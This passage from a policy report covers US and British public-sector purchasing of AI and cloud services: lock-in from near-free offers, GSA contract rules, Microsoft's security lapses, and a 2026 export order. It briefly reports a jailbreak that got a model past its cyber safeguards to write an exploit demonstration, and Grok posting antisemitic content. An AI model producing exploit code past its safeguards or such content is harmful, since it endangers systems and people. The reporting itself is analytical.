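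Paying by use shows an agency how much its staff use the model, and without a minimum spend the agency can send some of its work elsewhere. But the agreement fixes the size of the discount, and the announcements from GSA and OpenAI mention no cap on the normal rates. If OpenAI raises those rates, the agency's bill goes up in proportion.

### How a near-zero price creates lock-in

An agency puts a good deal of work into a product that costs it a dollar. Staff learn how the model behaves and which requests it handles badly. Technical teams connect it to document stores and approval processes. Conversations, uploaded files and shared projects pile up in the supplier's system. At renewal, the agency has to compare the supplier's new price with the price of a rival plus the cost of doing all that work again. It has a financial reason to stay as long as

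P ≤ R + S / T

where P is the supplier's yearly price per user, R is the rival's price, S is the one-off cost of switching one user and T is the number of years over which the agency spreads that cost.

Suppose switching takes eight hours of each person's time, at $60 an hour, and the agency spreads the $480 over three years, or $160 a year. If a rival charges $191 a year, the existing supplier can charge up to $351 before switching would save the agency money. The eight hours are only an illustration, but they show why a lab might give away a year of service. The lab loses some income during the offer, but the agency's staff build up the switching cost, S, that later helps the lab keep the agency as a customer.

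Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, accepts that the offers may not tie an agency to one product technically. She worries more that people will stay with whatever they have because moving is such a pain. She told a webinar that she "would weep" if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects, FedScoop reported. Federal procurement rules already address part of this problem. They direct contracting officers to guard against "buying-in", which means bidding below cost in the hope of recovering the loss on later work.

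Taking a tool away can also harm security. In a Thomson Reuters study that FedScoop cites, 27 per cent of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved. If an agency lets an offer lapse without a replacement, staff may put its documents into personal accounts, where the agency has no contract and no logs.

The first renewals went better for agencies than Tillipman predicted. She wrote in March that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," but OpenAI and Anthropic both offered large discounts at renewal. Competition probably explains much of this. Four labs were offering almost the same price at the same time, so an agency that tried two of them had already done part of the work of switching. After the president's order, the Treasury removed Claude within about a week, which also suggests that a chat tool is still fairly easy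 to drop.

One year is a short test, though. S rises as agencies go from asking models questions in a chat window to letting them work inside agency systems, and the labs are still discounting to win customers. The end of OpenAI's agreement in December 2028 will be a harder test than this autumn was.

### The rules buyers work under

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets rules for how civilian agencies buy AI. Its memorandum M-25-22, of April 2025, directs them to avoid lock-in by asking for portable data and models and for clear pricing, and to prefer American AI. M-26-04, of December 2025, carries out President Trump's July 2025 executive order against "woke AI". It requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and it asks suppliers for documents such as a model card, which summarizes a model's purpose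 and test results.

Neither memorandum sets a security standard of its own. FedRAMP and each agency's own authorisation do that job.

GSA then tried to write one contract clause to cover all of this. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", close to the term that Anthropic and the Pentagon had just fallen out over. It also barred models from refusing work because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but didn't require suppliers to retrain them, which seems to exempt refusals learned in training. M-25-22 states a preference for American AI, but the draft banned any component that a non-American company had made or controlled.

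After suppliers objected, GSA softened the clause in two steps. The June version dropped the ban on foreign components and, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), pulled back from the broad licence. It still drew more than 75 comments. Palantir told GSA that it was irrational to hold a company that only provides the platform responsible for a model it doesn't control, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Nvidia made a similar complaint about open-weight models, whose publishers would have had to protect government data they may never see.

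Both complaints are fair, but if the platform company can't answer for the model and the model's maker has no contract with the government, the agency has nobody to hold responsible for it. The final clause, which GSA issued on 28 September, settles this by placing obligations on any subcontractor that handles government data. The main contractor stays responsible overall and must use "best efforts" to vet the others (FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The rules on foreign control exempt suppliers of fully open models, who publish their code and training data as well as their weights, but not suppliers who publish only the weights.

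Most of the language on bias went too. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), a single duty replaced it, requiring suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model put accuracy and objectivity first. The government may still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause doesn't define, and may suspend a model at any time. Will (2026) found in *'Hallelujah'* that some suppliers remain uneasy, partly because the executive order on "unbiased" models is still in force.

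| Rule | Security evidence | Political conditions | Portability | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Terms for testing and monitoring | Preference for American AI | Yes | Yes |
| M-26-04 | Model documents, mostly about behaviour | Truthful and neutral models | No | No |
| GSA's March draft | Incident reports, access logs, notice of weaker safeguards | Neutral models, American AI only, any lawful use | Yes | No |
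| GSA's final clause | Incident reports, notice of weaker safeguards, government testing | Few, but tests for ideological content | Yes | No |

The final clause requires more useful security evidence than either memorandum. FedRAMP's rules let a provider add a model to an approved AI service and tell customers afterwards, but the clause requires 30 days' written notice before a contractor adds or replaces a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). When the model's maker retires a version, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days. The contractor also has seven days to report any change that materially weakens a model's safeguards, so staff may use the weaker model for a week before the agency is told.

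The clause addresses lock-in best for stored data. Contractors must let agencies export their data in open formats and must not obstruct a move to another service. At the end of the contract, they must delete what remains, including any model weights they have tuned for the agency. These rules do little about lock-in from staff habits or from prompts that work well with only one model. Only M-25-22 covers price, which creates the problem.

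The clause's timing also limits what it can do. GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue on 6 November 2026, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, about 15 months after the first $1 offer. Contracting officers can add it to existing contracts but don't have to.

### Grok and the weight of safety

On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on Elon Musk's social network, X. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the software that ran the bot on X, which it said was separate from the underlying model. On 14 July the Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth in September to ask how xAI had won the agreement.

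On 25 September, 11 weeks after the posts, GSA (2025) added Grok to OneGov for 42 cents, the lowest price and longest term of any AI agreement so far. The price included help from xAI's engineers. A version in line with FedRAMP's requirements was available only as an "upgrade path", so the 42-cent product came with less security evidence than its rivals. Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* shows that agencies could get a version of Claude that met FedRAMP's High level for one dollar. Google's offer included cloud products with High authorisation, according to FedScoop's *Google extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

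Grok later generated sexualised images of children, among other problems. In February 2026 a coalition of more than 30 campaign groups sent OMB its third letter about the chatbot, saying that Grok's "persistent and escalating failures" were incompatible with the administration's own requirements for the AI it buys. Agencies kept using it. By October the Department of Health and Human Services, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management were all using Grok to some degree, and the Department of Agriculture was sponsoring its application for FedRAMP High, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026). The Pentagon has also used Grok in Maven, according to an official's sworn court statement covered by the Slovenian news site 24ur in *Grok sodeloval pri napadih na 2000 ciljev v Iranu*.

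Price can't explain why GSA took Grok, since the most expensive of the four offers cost an agency only 58 cents more. Capability might explain it, because Grok 4 was among the strongest models in the summer of 2025 and GSA wanted a full set of frontier models. xAI's defence also has some merit. The version of Grok that agencies bought doesn't run on X or read its posts, so the July episode is weaker evidence about that version than the headlines implied.

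That would be a good reason to test the agency version, but GSA's announcement mentions no such test and instead covers price, computing power and winning the AI race. The rule on truthful and neutral models was the obvious one to apply to a chatbot that had praised Hitler, but OMB left Grok on the list. Politics is the most likely reason, given Musk's ties to the president, but the evidence is circumstantial. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes an October 2026 letter in which House Democrats asked the White House to preserve records of its official exchanges with chatbots and to give a closed-door briefing by 11 November. The letter followed reports that Trump had spent hours with Grok at a meeting with Musk.

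Safety seems to have mattered more to agency staff. FedScoop found that Grok has been less popular with staff at other agencies, although quality or habit could explain this just as well.

### What suppliers report about themselves

With so little public testing, agencies rely on what suppliers tell them. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), by Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, examines how useful that information is. It studies the AI FactSheet, a form that a coalition of more than 600 public bodies, mostly state and local, asks suppliers to fill in. The form has 23 open-ended questions on matters such as training data, performance and bias.

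The researchers collected 39 completed forms. Two researchers separately scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive), using a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, and then settled their differences. The team also interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public bodies, for about 20 hours in total.

Suppliers explained well what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got top marks for this. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score for training data. One supplier wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. None of the suppliers that reported results had tested on a public dataset, so buyers could not compare products.

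Bad faith explains only part of this. Suppliers expect anything they send to a government to become public under freedom-of-information laws and reach their competitors. Many build on another company's model and don't know how it was trained. Some saw the form as advertising, which is reasonable, since the coalition publishes the answers in a searchable list. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on the forms alone, but to use them to start a conversation and rely on audits, pilots and tests for evidence.

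The sample fits OneGov imperfectly, because the suppliers interviewed all had 200 staff or fewer and sold to cities and counties. OpenAI and Google train their own models, so they can't claim not to know about them. GSA's March draft also promised to keep suppliers' documents confidential, which would remove one reason for vagueness. But the big labs, like the small suppliers, want to look good. OpenAI's announcement of its new agreement reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now gets most first drafts of its literature reviews in under half an hour, and that Georgia's tax department digitises a form in 15 minutes instead of up to two weeks. It doesn't report how many errors the drafts or forms contained. Several FactSheets likewise gave hours saved instead of the performance information requested.

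Agencies need error rates most when they are choosing between models. Carvao, in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy*, notes that a new supplier's model may detect or miss different things in the same documents. An agency could see these differences by running its own test cases through several models, but that used to require several expensive contracts. In the autumn of 2025, an agency could have bought access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok at the same time for a total of $2.89.

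## Microsoft and the US government: security review of a supplier already installed

Microsoft made the government a free offer four years before the AI labs did, and it was in a stronger position because millions of federal employees already worked in Windows, Word and Outlook. Compatibility therefore favoured any product Microsoft added. This advantage also affects security review, because thousands of officials may already be using a Microsoft product by the time a reviewer finds something wrong with it.

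### From one cloud contract to four suppliers

In October 2019 the Department of Defense awarded Microsoft the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract, or JEDI, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The department wanted one company to run its general-purpose cloud, arguing that using several would slow the work and scatter its data. Amazon, which had been expected to win, sued, alleging that President Trump had pressed officials to deny it the contract because he disliked its founder, Jeff Bezos. A judge stopped work in February 2020, and in July 2021 the department cancelled the contract, saying the contract no longer met its needs.

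In December 2022 the Defense Department replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, under which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for orders up to a shared ceiling of $9 billion. The department can now turn to another company if one of the four performs badly. But a unit whose staff accounts and documents are already with Microsoft can put its next system on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, more easily than on a rival's. The department buys its email and office software separately, mostly from Microsoft, so competition for cloud orders doesn't affect those purchases.

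### A free year of security software

Microsoft sells its government office software in tiers. In 2021 many federal employees had the G3 licence, while Microsoft's best security tools came only with the G5, which costs nearly 60 per cent more at list price. Agencies already had security products from other companies, and for years most agencies declined to pay the difference.

In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in late 2020, Russian state hackers entered federal systems through SolarWinds' software and then exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product. When President Biden asked technology companies for help in August 2021, Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. Agencies could use the G5 security tools free for up to a year, and Microsoft's consultants would install them. In November 2024 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reconstructed the offer from interviews with eight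 former Microsoft employees who had worked on it.

The consultants probably mattered as much as the price. Earlier in 2021 Microsoft had offered a free trial of a single security tool, but fewer agencies accepted than it had hoped because new software is troublesome to install. This time Microsoft's consultants installed the software and trained agency staff. Salespeople also advised agencies to save money by dropping rival products that the G5 duplicated, which employees called the "take-out" strategy.

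The free year created the same kind of switching cost as the one-dollar AI offers, and removing the rival's product raised it. For example, if the G5 upgrade costs $60 per user a year and an agency already has a rival's security tools for $45, declining the upgrade saves $15. Once the agency has taken the free year and removed the rival's tools, Microsoft becomes the cheaper choice, with both companies' prices unchanged, if switching back would cost more than $15 per user for each year of the next contract.

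According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that took the offer, including all the armed services, began paying for the G5 at its next renewal, in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies did too. Microsoft replied that its "sole goal" had been to meet an urgent request from the administration, that it had no guarantee of later sales, and that customers kept the tools because they performed well. The Defense Department said it had tested several vendors' products and called the upgrade crucial to its security, but would not name the vendors.

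Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and Karan Sondhi, who gave his name, now works for a competitor. Still, they and Microsoft agree on the sequence of events and differ mainly on its motive, which matters little to an agency facing renewal. The legal objections are weaker. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, argued that the offer might have broken the rule against gifts from contractors, but he knew of no case that applied the rule this way. In April 2026 ProPublica used the episode to warn agencies about free AI products.

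### The stolen signing key

The theft of US officials' email in 2023 is relevant to whether the G5 was worth having. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a small piece of data signed with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature and lets the token's holder in without asking for the password again, so anyone who has the key can forge a token in someone else's name.

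A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, had obtained one of these keys. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a federal panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced its consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after a large outage linked to the procedure. It had no system to alert staff that an old key was still valid.

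The key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. But Microsoft had started publishing its consumer and business keys in one shared list, at customers' request, and had not properly updated the software that checks tokens to tell the two kinds of key apart. The mail service for businesses and governments therefore accepted tokens signed with a consumer key, which let the group open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, anywhere in the world.

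It used this access selectively, getting into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts in May and June 2023. The victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department detected the intruders on 15 June. Its security team had written its own alert using a log that records each time someone opens a message, which the department had only because it paid for Microsoft's G5 licence. The Commerce Department had no G5 licence and learned of the theft from Microsoft, which had kept no such records for it and could not supply them afterwards. British victims had the same problem. Microsoft was therefore right that the G5 made agencies safer, but the members of Congress who objected to paying extra for basic security were also right. The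 board agreed that providers should include such logs in the ordinary service.

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Its strongest evidence was a comparison with competitors. Google had rebuilt its identity system to record tokens as it issued them, which exposes forgeries, and Amazon gave each customer separate keys, whereas a single Microsoft key could sign for everybody. Microsoft investigated 46 theories but did not find out how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it published a likely explanation. It soon realised that it had no evidence for part of the explanation, but corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

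In its summary, the board recommended reforms to Microsoft, the wider industry and the government's rules, but it didn't recommend that agencies move their email to another provider. This was defensible, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the end of June 2023, and moving so many mailboxes would have created other risks. But customers couldn't know whether the thieves had taken other keys. The board also recommended that the government set up special reviews of approved cloud services after especially serious incidents, which suggests that approval was hard to reopen once given.

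The Defense Department's purchases continued much as before. In May 2024, a month after the board's report came out, two senators wrote to the department's chief information officer, John Sherman, who had served on the board. They accused the department of "doubling down on a failed strategy" of dependence on Microsoft. Sherman later defended the earlier upgrades, telling ProPublica of Microsoft's product that "we knew it worked". The Trump administration has since disbanded the board.

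### Engineers in China

The Defense Department requires anyone who handles its sensitive cloud data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident, but Microsoft maintains its cloud with engineers around the world. In July 2025, ProPublica reported how Microsoft had reconciled this requirement with its global workforce for nearly a decade.

An engineer, often in China, opened a request to fix or update something. An American with a security clearance, called a "digital escort", took the request and met the engineer on an online call. The engineer briefly described the job and sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's system. These systems held data just below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations. One staffing company, Insight Global, advertised an escort job that started at $18 an hour and required a clearance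 but not programming skill. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with staff in China.

Escorts were supposed to stop spying and sabotage, but many could not tell a repair from an attack. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. Microsoft said the foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data and that it had other controls, including internal review of requests and automated checks of code. Session logs would also help investigators afterwards. Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer misused the arrangement.

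Wide use of Microsoft's products doesn't explain why the government first accepted foreign support staff, because Microsoft was still trying to win the business in about 2016. Defense Department officials asked at the time why it couldn't hire Americans for the work. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with them, told ProPublica that the labour costs would have made the move to the cloud too expensive. Price decided the matter, though competitors' statements cast some doubt on his argument. Google said that staff who met the government's citizenship and location rules supported its sensitive systems (Dudley, 2025, *Microsoft Used China-Based Support for Multiple U.S. Agencies, Potentially Exposing Sensitive Data*). Amazon and Oracle ruled out support from China but not from other foreign countries.

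Poor disclosure kept the escort arrangement going. Microsoft says it told the government about the escorts and the government approved. Microsoft's 125-page security plan from February 2025, which ProPublica obtained, describes "escorted access" for staff who have not passed screening, but it does not mention that those staff might be foreigners or work in China. The Defense Department's IT agency accepted the plan. When reporters first asked the agency about escorts, its spokesman could not find anyone who had heard of them. A former Insight Global contractor had complained to a Defense Department hotline in 2024, but the IT agency's inspector general closed the case and referred it to management.

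Within days of the story, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for the department's systems (Nextgov, *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems*, 2025). In August Hegseth told all the department's contractors to do the same (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*). He also sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" about a breach of trust, opened an investigation into whether the engineers had planted anything in the code, and ordered an outside audit. ProPublica noted that such a letter is milder than a cure notice, which can lead to the end of a contract.

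Hegseth had written that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain the department's systems. The department's September rules were narrower. ProPublica reported that they ban staff from adversarial countries but let other foreign engineers keep working under escort, as long as the escort understands the technology and the provider logs every command. In December 2025 Congress barred anyone in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud, and required a briefing by 1 June 2026. When ProPublica asked that month about the investigation and the audit, the Pentagon did not reply.

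Senator Jeanne Shaheen reminded Hegseth that she had written a 2018 law requiring contractors to disclose when hostile countries ask to see their source code. The Defense Department took six years to propose a rule to implement it.

Six months after his letter to Microsoft, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, though Anthropic had stated its terms openly. He treated the companies differently partly because Microsoft changed its practice when he objected, while Anthropic refused to change its terms, and probably partly because his department depends more on Microsoft. The department took about seven months to replace Claude on classified networks. It would need far longer to replace the software most of its staff use for email, so a threat to remove Microsoft would not have been believable.

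### Approving GCC High

The clearest evidence that wide use affects approval comes from Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of office services for sensitive unclassified data that includes email and Teams. ProPublica published a history of GCC High in March 2026, based on internal FedRAMP documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

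| Date | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | The Justice Department approves GCC High for its own use and deploys it | Interviews |
| April 2020 | FedRAMP begins its review | Interviews with former reviewers |
| October 2023 | FedRAMP's interim director ends the review without approval | His email to Microsoft |
| December 2023 | Microsoft and Justice Department officials object at a meeting | Minutes and two people who attended |
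| Second half of 2024 | A new team starts again and examines two of the many services | A summary of its findings |
| 26 December 2024 | FedRAMP authorises GCC High, with conditions | The authorisation; people familiar with its cover report |

The argument was mostly about encryption. FedRAMP wanted a diagram for each service showing how data moves between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. A hacker who gets in at a point where the data isn't encrypted can read it. Reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this much detail. They asked Microsoft to start with email alone, and Microsoft sent a paper that described its general approach but left out the details they needed. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, the reviewers still had no complete diagram.

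John Bergin, who dealt with FedRAMP for Microsoft, said that no standard existed for drawing the diagrams, so the reviewers could always find something missing. He also argued that an outside assessor had already recommended GCC High. If FedRAMP distrusted the assessors it accredits, he said, it should take that up with them. He was right that the process was badly designed. But the company under review chooses and pays its assessor, and a former reviewer said that two of Microsoft's assessors had privately told FedRAMP they couldn't get enough information. Kratos, one of the two, denies this and stands by its assessment.

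For a while, the 2023 email theft made it easier for FedRAMP to refuse to approve GCC High. The hackers had broken into GCC, the cheaper version of the service, which FedRAMP had approved. The White House asked FedRAMP for a briefing. Brian Conrad, the programme's interim director, said the White House backed him in holding every provider to the same standard. He ended the GCC High review a few months later.

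The second team did no better with Microsoft. It found fundamental problems in how the company scanned for weaknesses and fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It recommended approval anyway, writing in its summary: "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H." Microsoft says that FedRAMP never sent it these findings. When ProPublica read them to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning".

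GCC High had gained those users because FedRAMP's own rules let an agency do its own assessment and deploy a product while FedRAMP was still reviewing it. The Justice Department's decision put GCC High in FedRAMP's public catalogue as "in process", which other agencies took as a good sign. Defence contractors bought it too, because Microsoft told them it met the requirements. The reviewers kept asking for diagrams out of caution, but each year they waited made it harder to refuse. A refusal in the spring of 2020 would have affected mainly the Justice Department, while one in December 2024 would have disrupted several agencies and much of the defence industry.

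The people who had to justify the purchase had a stake in the outcome of FedRAMP's review. Melinda Rogers had approved GCC High at the Justice Department, and without FedRAMP's approval she would have been the official responsible if hackers had got in. At the December 2023 meeting, she sat beside Bergin and criticised FedRAMP's work. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the hiring had "absolutely no connection" with the review.

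FedRAMP had options between refusal and full approval, such as closing the service to new users while letting existing ones stay. That would have kept some pressure on Microsoft without cutting anyone off. Instead, FedRAMP attached conditions and a report warning of unknown risks, and told agencies to look into the matter themselves. Microsoft says it has met the conditions.

FedRAMP has few people to check cloud services. It now has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. GSA, which houses the programme, told ProPublica that it is up to agencies to decide whether a service is secure enough. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Congress's auditors found gaps in how the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration monitored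 their cloud services. The State Department's own alert caught the 2023 theft, so if it has trouble monitoring its services, a smaller agency will probably do worse. Engineers in China had also worked on GCC High, and a Justice Department employee told ProPublica that the department learned this from the press.

### British councils

Microsoft also leads the British market for public sector AI. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has won contracts worth more than £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times as much as second-placed Palantir and far more than the rest of the market combined. If Microsoft has over half the market and Palantir has over a third as much as Microsoft, the effective number of suppliers is below about 3.6. The contract figure comes from the data company Tussell's tracker of AI purchases across the public sector, so it doesn't measure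 what councils spend.

The study's own evidence is 17 interviews, conducted between June and August 2025, with officials, practitioners and people outside government who work on public services. One said councils were "at the mercy of vendors to an extent", because suppliers might act on their feedback late or never. Another complained that there were only a few suppliers and that they wanted to add their own AI to council systems and charge for it. That complaint was about specialist firms, so it is weak evidence about Microsoft.

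The interviews help explain why councils take what their existing suppliers offer. About 2 per cent of local public-sector staff have a digital or data background, compared with 6 per cent across the public sector. Interviewees said that error rates rarely came up in council discussions of AI. A council that can't compare products will tend to favour the assistant that comes with its office software. In one case, a social worker used Microsoft's Copilot, which has relied heavily on models from the company's partner OpenAI, to summarise an assessment. The summary was "completely different" from the original. If she hadn't noticed, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan.

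### New flaws and an outage in 2026

AI has made Microsoft's older code a more pressing problem. In April 2026 the company searched its own products with Anthropic's Mythos model, which found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley, 2026) reports that by mid-May the model was finding flaws faster than engineers could fix them. Agencies that use SharePoint therefore depend on Microsoft to fix the flaws before someone else finds them. Judging whether SharePoint is worse than its competitors would require searching their products in the same way.

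In November 2026, Outlook, Teams and Copilot failed for millions of users for almost 24 hours. Microsoft said the cause was a fault from an earlier network upgrade that surfaced after a recent change, not an attack or AI. *Microsoft faces Washington scrutiny after global outage* (Miller) reports that congressional staff could not use Outlook and that work stopped in the middle of a crowded session. European governments have their own worries about relying on Microsoft, but many of the European Union's central institutions kept working. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, called the outage a reminder of "concentration risk" and asked Microsoft and the federal cyber-defence agency for more information. Contracts with other cloud companies are little help in such an outage unless someone has already set up a second mail system and copied the mailboxes to it.

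## June 2026: an export order makes two models unavailable worldwide

In June 2026, a US government order made Anthropic's two newest models unavailable to its customers for 18 days. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud providers could restore access, whereas Microsoft's engineers could repair the fault behind the November outage.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners, who use it to find weaknesses in software before attackers do.

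At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Until further notice, the company needed a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times (2026). American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreign staff of American companies, including Anthropic's own. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

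The order also applied to foreign persons inside the United States, such as a Canadian engineer in Ohio, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. A model provider usually knows which account a request comes from, but not the nationality of the employee who typed it. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. It explained this the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

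Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the legal duty fell on Anthropic, so the platforms could do nothing for their customers. An agency that bought Claude through both Amazon and Google still depended on a single supplier, Anthropic.

A service that is down 0.5 per cent of the time, like those in the opening section's example, would take about ten years to accumulate eighteen days of downtime. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and all of Anthropic's older models kept running. Woodward and Rogoyski say that businesses that had built the new models into their work stopped mid-task. This is surely true of some, but few can have built much in three days. The episode shows that a government can withdraw a model worldwide in one evening, but it gives much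 less evidence about the damage to a ministry that has relied on a model for two years.

### The disputed jailbreak

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

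David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the result as close to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) includes both accounts. They are partly compatible, since Anthropic could be right about the flaw and still have handled worried officials badly.

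Anthropic reran the test on eight less capable models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same exploit demonstration, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The government has not published its own evidence.

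The Council on Foreign Relations reported two other claims about the order. One was that the real trigger was Anthropic's sharing of a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company, and the other was that the order continued the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth's public delight at the order encouraged the second theory but doesn't prove it.

### Is using a model an export?

The legal argument matters to every foreign government that uses an American model over the network. Commerce often sends "is-informed" letters, which privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain sales. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that earlier letters mostly concerned chips and chipmaking equipment for particular customers in China, but this one covered every foreigner in the world.

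Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets Commerce control emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the concern about foreign spies, but no precedent for using that concern to require licences worldwide.

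The harder problem is that only the answer leaves the country when a customer in Paris sends a question to a model in Virginia. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if they did not hand over the technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce lacked it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

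Rozenshtein still considers the authority plausible, more so than the supply-chain designation. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might contain such information. That argument supports controls on dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use also depends on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

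### How access came back

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its direct customers on 1 July. It promised cloud customers access "as quickly as possible" and was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

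Customers got back a slightly different product. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to catch the technique Amazon found. It blocks that technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Spencer Fane advises buyers to specify in their contracts whether a change like this, made at a government's request, counts as a material change in the service.

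Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The detailed terms are secret, and Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks them or "should circumstances change".

### How allies reacted

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported fears of an American "kill switch" and calls for technological sovereignty. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagreed, arguing in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been legitimate or clumsy but was not a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally.

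He is probably right about the motive, since American users lost the models too. But the process did little to protect allies from accidental harm. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House hearing that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it. The departments that deal with allies every day therefore had no formal chance to object.

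Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost access with everyone else. Britain was already spending £2 billion to expand its public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. They conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mostly a matter for diplomacy.

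### From an order to requests

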